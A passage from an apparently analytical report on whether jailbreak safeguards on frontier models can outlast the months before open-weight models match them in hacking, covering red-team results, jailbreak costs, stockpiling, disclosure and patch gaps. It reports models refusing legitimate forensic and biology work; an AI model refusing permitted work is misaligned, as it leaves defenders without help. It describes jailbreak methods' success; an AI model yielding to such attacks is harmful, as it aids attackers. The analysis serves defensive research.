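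Suppose a model gives attackers uplift for three months, during which the blocks on it prevent three successful attacks a month. The blocks also cause one attack a month, for as long as they are in place, by slowing defenders. If the developer lifts them after three months, they will have prevented nine attacks and caused three. If it keeps them for a year, they will still have prevented only nine but caused 12. The earlier case for time-bounded release would therefore favour lifting them after three months. Saxe in effect argues that the blocks do more harm than good from the first day.

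Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, describes how model refusals hinder incident responders, the people who investigate and contain attacks. Bianco works at Talos, the threat research arm of Cisco, which sells security products. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help with the forensic work, and the model refused. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Most organisations, Bianco writes, couldn't have switched at short notice. Attackers don't face this delay because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them.

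Bianco says the trade-off "used to be worth it", when hosted models were far enough ahead to make up for their refusals. Since then, open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning while newer hosted models have become more restrictive. If that is right, some developers are tightening their safeguards when, under the time-bounded argument, they should be starting to relax them. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted one in reserve.

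Biologists have a similar complaint. SecureBio found that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions rose from about 37% to 57% between early October and early November 2026, which is still far short of answering them all.

Programmes that give vetted defenders less restricted models partly address this. A large security company can join before it needs help, but a small firm in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply. The Hugging Face case is also a single incident, and Bianco doesn't say how much damage the delay caused.

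Saxe's argument also has a gap. If attackers avoid hosted models because developers monitor and block them, more might return once developers stopped blocking them. Monitoring alone would then have to catch the people whom classifiers now block. Saxe observed in July 2026 that AI had mostly strengthened existing attack methods, but that observation can't show what happens when everyone has access to the more capable models released since.

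Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because the alternative might be Chinese-controlled models running commands on critical servers across the democratic world. Saxe accepts that this would help some attackers but judges the danger from foreign-controlled software to be much greater. This is a separate argument, because no one can monitor a downloaded model or respond when someone misuses it.

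Neither Saxe nor Bianco argues for opening up biological weapons knowledge, where defenders have no quick fix. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when stakes are high and uncertainty is deep. Saxe and Bianco's case for wider access therefore looks much stronger for ordinary hacking than for mass-casualty weapons.

### Where the four positions part

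| Position | Can anyone know the delay before release? | How long is the window? | Does response work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is enough | Yes, well enough to limit the chance of an early break | Short enough for safeguards to outlast | The argument doesn't need it |
| Delay counts only with monitoring and withdrawal | Only roughly, so testing must continue | The developer needn't forecast it exactly | Yes, if harm builds slowly and the developer acts on time |
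| Delay protects too little | Not with the confidence that a catastrophe demands | The danger can outlast the uplift by decades | Not once an attacker has copied what matters |
| Safeguards cost more than they buy | It matters little, because attackers have other models | A few months at most, for hacking | Yes, and it should do most of the work |

Despite their different labels, Saxe's position and that of Clymer and colleagues both rely on a developer that watches for misuse and reacts quickly. They differ over whether the developer should also block requests in the meantime. The answer depends on how many attackers the blocks stop and how many defenders they hinder. A long open-weight lag would weaken Saxe's case, while a very short one would leave little to protect under the first two positions.

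Better measurements of the lag would be less likely to persuade critics who think delay protects too little. These critics count the danger that remains after every model offers the same help, while the time-bounded argument includes only the danger that one release adds. The two amounts may be similar for hazards that defenders can repair, but for a pathogen they could differ greatly however accurately anyone measured D and W.

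## How well the delay can be measured before release

The jailbreak delay, D, is measured in calendar time from the day of release, so nobody can observe it beforehand. Testers instead publish how many hours an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, what share of attacks succeeded, or how much the search cost. These figures can help show that one model's safeguards are stronger than another's. To estimate the date of a jailbreak from them, or the chance of an early one, a developer has to add assumptions about attackers that can't be checked with these tests.

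### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert searched for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer requests about biological misuse. This took ten minutes for the first model, where a publicly known weakness was enough, and more than seven hours for the second, where the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute says the second took about 40 times as much effort, and links the difference to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

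It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The 40-fold figure is imprecise because each of the two times appears to come from a single successful search. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, as in the earlier examples, a 40-fold difference between two single searches is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from almost no improvement to a thousandfold one. The change from a known weakness to a new jailbreak is probably better evidence of progress than the ratio.

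Developers can learn little about one kind of misuse from results for another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives a delay of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. The institute found that general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness across the models in one public competition. Robustness seems to depend mainly on how much work the company has put into its defences, so each new model needs its own test.

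*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the same team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But the institute's red-teamers are unusually skilled, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on the second model.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

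Anthropic can draw on much more testing time. In early 2025 it invited the public to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the screening systems behind the eight-question challenge described earlier. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people spent over 3,700 hours attacking these classifiers, with one fully successful attack.

The strength of that result depends on whose hours are counted and what qualifies as a success. The four people who completed the challenge averaged about 50 hours each, but this average leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Their hours should be counted too, just as RAND had to count the software flaws that were still secret when its study ended. Dividing all 3,700 hours by the four successes gives one success per 925 hours, while counting only the one fully successful attack gives one per 3,700 hours.

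All three figures are defensible. Fifty hours is a fair guide to how long the most successful attackers take, and the larger figures are based on the output of a mixed crowd. A developer who wants to justify a release will prefer 3,700, but a regulator worried about a few skilled attackers should probably start from 50.

The institute later beat the same classifiers with an automated attack, so human hours may no longer be the right unit at all.

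Anthropic has since changed the design. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, a general-release model from September 2026, has a detector that checks the model's internal activity on all traffic for signs of hacking requests. The detector passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. The 2025 results are therefore a doubtful guide to the newer safeguards, which have only a short track record.

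In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 25 harmful biology requests on three earlier Claude models and checked the results against the classifier Anthropic was using at the time. With the strongest jailbreak, 92% to 100% of the requests got through. The researchers work at Anthropic, and an outsider might have needed far more effort to do the same. Still, the result shows that a method that works nearly every time can exist even when thousands of hours of human attacks have mostly failed.

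### A price in dollars

When software searches for attacks, money is a more natural unit than hours. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used that unit to compare four hosted models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 techniques, most from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked the other 500.

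The attacks had to work on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Any attack that succeeded on at least half of eight requests in a domain was then tested on 24 new ones. If it passed that round too, it was tested on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set, a looser standard than Clymer and colleagues' formal definition.

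They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that Grok and Gemini were each jailbroken for under $300. The exact figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it works reliably, and gains little from several versions of the same idea. Allowing for this, Timm and colleagues estimate that a first universal jailbreak would cost $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini,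 depending on the domain. They found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models.

Biology safeguards may look stronger than they are partly because of grading errors. Three automated graders decided whether each attack had worked, and human reviewers checked a sample of 600 responses. The graders missed 33% of the real successes in biology, more than in any other domain. If they missed a third at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be quite that uniform, because the graders passed ten biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no jailbreak is weaker evidence of security in biology than in other domains, and biology is where an early jailbreak could do the most harm.

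For the 12 combinations of model and domain in which they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound on the cost of finding one. They are 95% confident that, if one exists, an attacker using their approach would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The bound is the same for all 12, from Grok 4.5 on biology to Fable 5 in every domain, so it can't be used to rank them. It is also well within the budget of up to $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical novices.

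The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and one without it would pay more. An attacker with better methods might pay less, since the test didn't include attacks that adapt to the target model. It also didn't include tasks in which the model works as an agent over many steps, which matter most for hacking. FAR.AI presents the leaderboard as a minimum standard, so failing it shows that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, but passing it isn't "a certificate of safety".

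### Results for newer models

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of test matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. But according to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks before release, so FAR.AI faced stronger safeguards. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

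The results for GPT-5.5 were split in the same way. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that FAR.AI found nothing, while the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. The simplest explanation is that FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks, while the institute's experts could keep changing theirs.

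Anthropic's recent models have a cleaner record. SC Media reports that participants in the Fable 5 bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that each worked on one task, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes breaking the model's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Trajectory Labs, a contractor, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending more than 6,500 requests to try to reproduce exploits for known software flaws. It completed none with Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, though some misuse requires no jailbreak. It reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic judged that they consisted of requests its policy allows.

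| Model | Tester | Effort | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Bug bounty participants | About 1,000 hours | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI | 1,500 attacks | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute | Hours, in some cases | Found in every round before launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | 1,500 attacks | None |
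| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | 1,500 attacks | 249 |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | 1,500 attacks | 448 |

Developers also publish success rates from their own automated tests. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real cyber work. It later revised the test and reran it on several models, and Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5.

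OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work on Astra and has run new rounds of automated attacks.

These are large improvements, but a success rate doesn't show how long an attacker would need to succeed. If 8.5% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one attack will often refuse the next for the same reason. Account bans may also stop the attacker before the tenth try. The same success rate could therefore correspond to a delay of an afternoon or a year.

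### What a test without a break can show

A test in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak can only put a limit on how easy they are to find. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours on a model without a break. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean result is

e^(−3,000λ)

The chance of seeing no break in 3,000 hours falls to 5% when the hourly break rate λ is about 3/3,000, or one break per 1,000 hours. This follows the statistical rule of three, which says that after n hours without a break, any rate up to 3/n is compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

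In one day, a large public can spend 1,000 hours trying to break a new model, since that takes only 2,000 people at half an hour each. At the highest break rate compatible with the test, the chance of a break on the first day would be 63%. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any model. The real rate may be far lower, but a test of this length can't show that, even if it finds no breaks.

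The tests of recent models are shorter. By the same rule, the 1,000-hour bounty on Fable 5 is compatible with one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, and Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing on Fable 5.1 are compatible with one per 25 hours.

The time-bounded argument needs much more testing than this. Suppose the window of uplift, W, is six months and the public spends 1,000 hours a day attacking the model. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the chance of a successful attack in that window is at most 5% would need about 10.6 million hours of testing with no successful attack. That is 58 times the hours the public would spend over the six months, and it would take more than 5,000 people working full time for a year.

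This arithmetic may overstate the red-teaming needed. An hour of casual effort by a member of the public is probably worth much less than an hour of expert red-teaming, if only because thousands of users will try the same things. If it is worth a hundredth as much, the developer needs only about 106,000 expert hours, or roughly 50 people for a year, which a large company could afford. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed ratio of one hundredth, which a test that finds no break can't be used to estimate.

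More hours of testing also help less if all the testers think alike. FAR.AI would not have resolved its disagreement with the UK AI Security Institute over GPT-5.6 Sol by running the same 1,500 attacks again.

### Why the real delay could be longer

An expert's first break may come well before attackers have anything they can use, because the attackers may be less skilled and the jailbreak may make the model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, for example, the jailbroken model's answers were less detailed. If an attacker needs the missing detail, D should run until someone finds a jailbreak that preserves it.

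Jailbreaks seem to reduce models' accuracy less as the models improve. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to Claude models of different strengths and measured their accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% when it could reason at length, and only about 2% under the most effective jailbreak.

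Jailbreaks reduced performance less on simple recall than on reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on the test that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing lost 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks. The jailbreak tax may therefore still give some protection against misuse in long, complicated projects, which matter most for weapons.

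Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of capability. That seems right for a time-bounded argument, because the loss is smallest for the most capable models, which are likely to give attackers the most uplift. An average over 28 jailbreaks is also reassuring only if attackers can't choose the one that preserves the most capability.

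### Why the real delay could be shorter

Some attackers may already have a jailbreak and be waiting for a better model. The toy model in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, introduced earlier, shows when that would pay. Let h be the half-life of a saved jailbreak in months, and τ the time in which AI capabilities double. After Δ months, the jailbreak still works with probability 2^(−Δ/h). If it does, its value has grown from 1 to 1 + Δ/τ, because the model assumes that each doubling adds the same amount. The expected value of waiting is

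U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest when

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ

or at zero if that number is negative. With h = 12 and τ = 4.3, this gives the 13-month wait mentioned earlier. By then there is a 47% chance that the jailbreak still works, but it is worth about four times as much. The attacker can therefore expect nearly twice the payoff of using it immediately.

An attacker gains by waiting only if h is longer than τ × ln 2, which here is about three months. A developer who finds and closes hidden weaknesses faster than that would leave attackers no reason to save them. If the value of a jailbreak doubled along with capabilities instead of growing by equal steps, an attacker facing a 12-month half-life would do best to wait indefinitely. The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption about criminal profits that nobody is well placed to check.

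The commentary calls it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as governments and criminals stockpile software exploits. It also suggests that many capable attackers haven't started yet, because models have been too weak to be worth attacking. In both cases, red-teamers and developers would see only the weaker attacks before release.

0DIN's private catalogue of jailbreaks provides some evidence about how well saved techniques last. 0DIN reports that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which it lost access to before it had finished testing. The decline suggests that most techniques don't keep working for many releases, which makes a long half-life less plausible for the typical jailbreak. But the 11 known to work on Fable 5 worked on its first day. If even one of them was universal, D was zero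 for anyone who held it and wanted to misuse the model.

People who find jailbreaks may also have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete reporting route. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme.

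In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply. A developer that handles reports this way may honestly believe that nobody has broken its model.

Anthropic's reporting terms are better for hacking. It accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement, and lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay for these reports, so a researcher who wants money might sell the jailbreak instead. People who intend to misuse a model have no reason to report anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models.

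Developers also grade the severity of the reports they receive, often by rules they don't publish. Gleave has a professional interest in more outside testing because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But developers do have an incentive to understate severity, because a confirmed universal jailbreak is bad publicity, and this makes a clean public record weaker evidence of strong safeguards.

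Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard and pass them to every affected developer. It would also publish how often jailbreaks appear in each model, how severe they are and how long fixes take. If it recorded when each model was released and when someone first reported a universal jailbreak, analysts could study safeguards as RAND studied software flaws, using real histories instead of assuming a constant rate. The data would still omit jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, but a developer could compare its forecast for the next model with some past delays.

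## How long the window of uplift lasts

The window of uplift, W, can close because attackers get an equally good model elsewhere or because defences improve, but only better defences reduce the danger itself.

Write M for the time from release until attackers can get a matching model, and F for the time until defenders have fixed enough to make the capability much less harmful. The uplift ends at whichever comes first:

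W = min(M, F)

The hazard lasts until F, when the repairs are finished. If a matching model appears after six months and the repairs take two years, the uplift ends after six months, but attackers can use the capability against unfinished defences for another 18 months.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

For hacking, the most likely substitute is an open-weight model, so M is roughly the open-weight lag. Researchers usually estimate the lag by testing an open model, finding the earliest closed model that does about as well, and counting the months between them.

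In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate, published in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, rests on two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded novice and some for an expert with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched a closed model five months older.

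The second kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish alone. One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few ranges. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or just couldn't keep a long plan going. The ranges have no active defenders, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-run company.

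The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. This puts models that have taken different tests on one scale. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

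P / (1 − P) = 10^((a − b)/400)

Here P is the chance of solving the task, a is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it 91% of the time if its ability rose by 400 points. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

AI models currently improve a lot in four months. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both only two months older, scored 41% and 57%.

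*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* instead measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, which implies that it could handle tasks about half as long.

The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one score. Barry writes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is six to seven months behind on this score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, which is between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165). They caution that some models' scores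 come from only a few tests.

Anthropic's researchers think open models have come closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both are strong at building complete exploits by themselves. The researchers write that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

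| Source | Open model | What it was compared on | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of task | Closed frontier | 5.7 months |
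| Barry | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen benchmarks | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Exploit building | Mythos Preview | Less than 5 months |

The two governments also jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with others on ExploitBench. It came out on July 23, about a week before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Tests at that stage can give defenders a little warning before attackers can download a model.

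For general ability, the lag is a little shorter than most of the hacking estimates. Epoch AI found that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

### Counting the months

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag to different end dates. AISI measures to the open model's release. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months runs to October 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3's release. If Epoch AI had measured to that release in August, the same scores would have given four to five months, similar to the estimates for GLM-5.2. A lag measured to the present grows by a day every day until a new open model appears. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had risen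 from 64 days to 93 by December 3.

A developer needs to know how long open models will take to match the model it is about to release. Past lags are a reasonable guide to this while closed models improve steadily, but a poor one after a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If open models had kept following the old trend five months behind, they would have needed about a year to match it. According to Anthropic, open models matched it in less than five months. AISI had warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

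W also starts at the hosted model's release, which may be well after the capability first appears. Fable 5 reached the public in June, two months after defenders got Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 caught up in August, the window for the public model lasted less than three months, because the rest of the lag had passed during staged access. By Epoch AI's scores, the window was still open in October.

An open model's release date can also be unclear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, so the window of uplift ended later than the announcement suggests.

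A company preparing for unprotected hacking models should plan for the shortest plausible lag, perhaps four months or less, while a developer whose release depends on outlasting the uplift should plan for the longest. If, as before, jailbreaks arrive at a constant rate and take 12 months on average, the chance of one inside the window is 28% for a four-month window, 44% for seven months and 57% for ten. The ten-month figure dates from 2025, and a developer could fairly argue that open models have sped up since. But M depends on a handful of companies, and any of them could fall behind or stop publishing weights.

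As the lag shrinks, the condition D > W becomes easier to meet, but the world becomes more dangerous because attackers get an unprotected model sooner.

### When equal scores don't mean equal help

An open model may catch up on one hacking skill long before another. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at building exploits. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it was behind the leading models.

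An attacker who only needs help finding a flaw may have had a substitute for Fable 5 since August, while one who wants a model to carry out a whole intrusion may still have none. A cautious developer would estimate M separately for each skill and use the longest estimate.

A less capable model's low price can make up for some of its lack of skill. AISI estimated that a full run on its 32-step range cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

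Longer runs also help. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when GPT-5.3 Codex retried tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the whole lag. An open model might gain less, because retrying doesn't help if the model lacks a skill the task requires. V4-Pro is cheap, but it got less far on the range than a mid-tier Claude model seven months older. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

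The built-in safeguards of open models do little to prolong the period in which a hosted model offers uplift beyond them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

Attackers seem to be using both open and hosted models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 soon after its release, which shows interest but doesn't confirm any attacks. Stronger evidence came in November, when CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported findings from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access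 to other models. The trade in resold access suggests that open models aren't yet a complete substitute for hosted ones, though some buyers may only want convenience.

Some open developers also remove hazardous knowledge before they publish a model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement, and an attacker could try to restore the rest with further training. If all the leading open developers removed more, M for hacking could become much longer than the general lag. That would be good for security, but safeguards on hosted models would have to hold for longer.

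### How quickly defenders can repair software

Mozilla may be close to the best case. In April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

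Other software gets fixed much more slowly. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software through Project Glasswing. In November the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger, but even if the true share were five times as high, most would still have been open.

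A fix also doesn't protect users until they install it. In the meantime, it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied this delay, known as the patch gap, using six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six within 48 hours, using about $1,000 of computing per version.

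The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including setup and early trials, so a first-time attacker would have paid more than $1,000. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

Anthropic had already found that closed models could build working exploits from software fixes. Mythos Preview built eight from 18 recent Firefox fixes and eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. By autumn, anyone could download a model that did similar work on Firefox.

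Early access to strong models can therefore make the patch gap more dangerous for a while. Defenders find more flaws and publish more fixes, and attackers may be able to work out a flaw from its fix. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but an attacker who needs less than two days to exploit a flaw still has time to attack before the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to ordinary users faster.

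F is probably weeks for an up-to-date browser and years for a neglected server. Many attackers still rely on neglected servers. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that attackers' use of previously unknown flaws had not visibly increased, probably because they can still get in through flaws that are years old. Finding and fixing new flaws quickly does little for an organisation that hasn't installed the old fixes.

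### After the open models arrived

If M ends before F, there should be a period when attackers have the capability but defenders aren't ready for it. The months since GLM-5.3's release are an early test of how bad that period is.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Open models were catching up, but Uren's conclusion was probably premature, since the best one at the time, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

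Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, at first thought the danger was exaggerated. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little sign that much had changed and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, a leak would have increased attacks by speeding up an existing trend. Within weeks, a run of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks had become known as "Black October".

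In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and not being a cyber expert. Lambert no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would also have to get people to visit a malicious page. At the end of October, most of the disruption was still confined to companies running large digital products.

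Two months without a disaster is weak evidence that the period after M is safe, since criminals need time to adopt new tools and F is years away for much of the world's software. The lack of a disaster so far does count against the most extreme forecasts.

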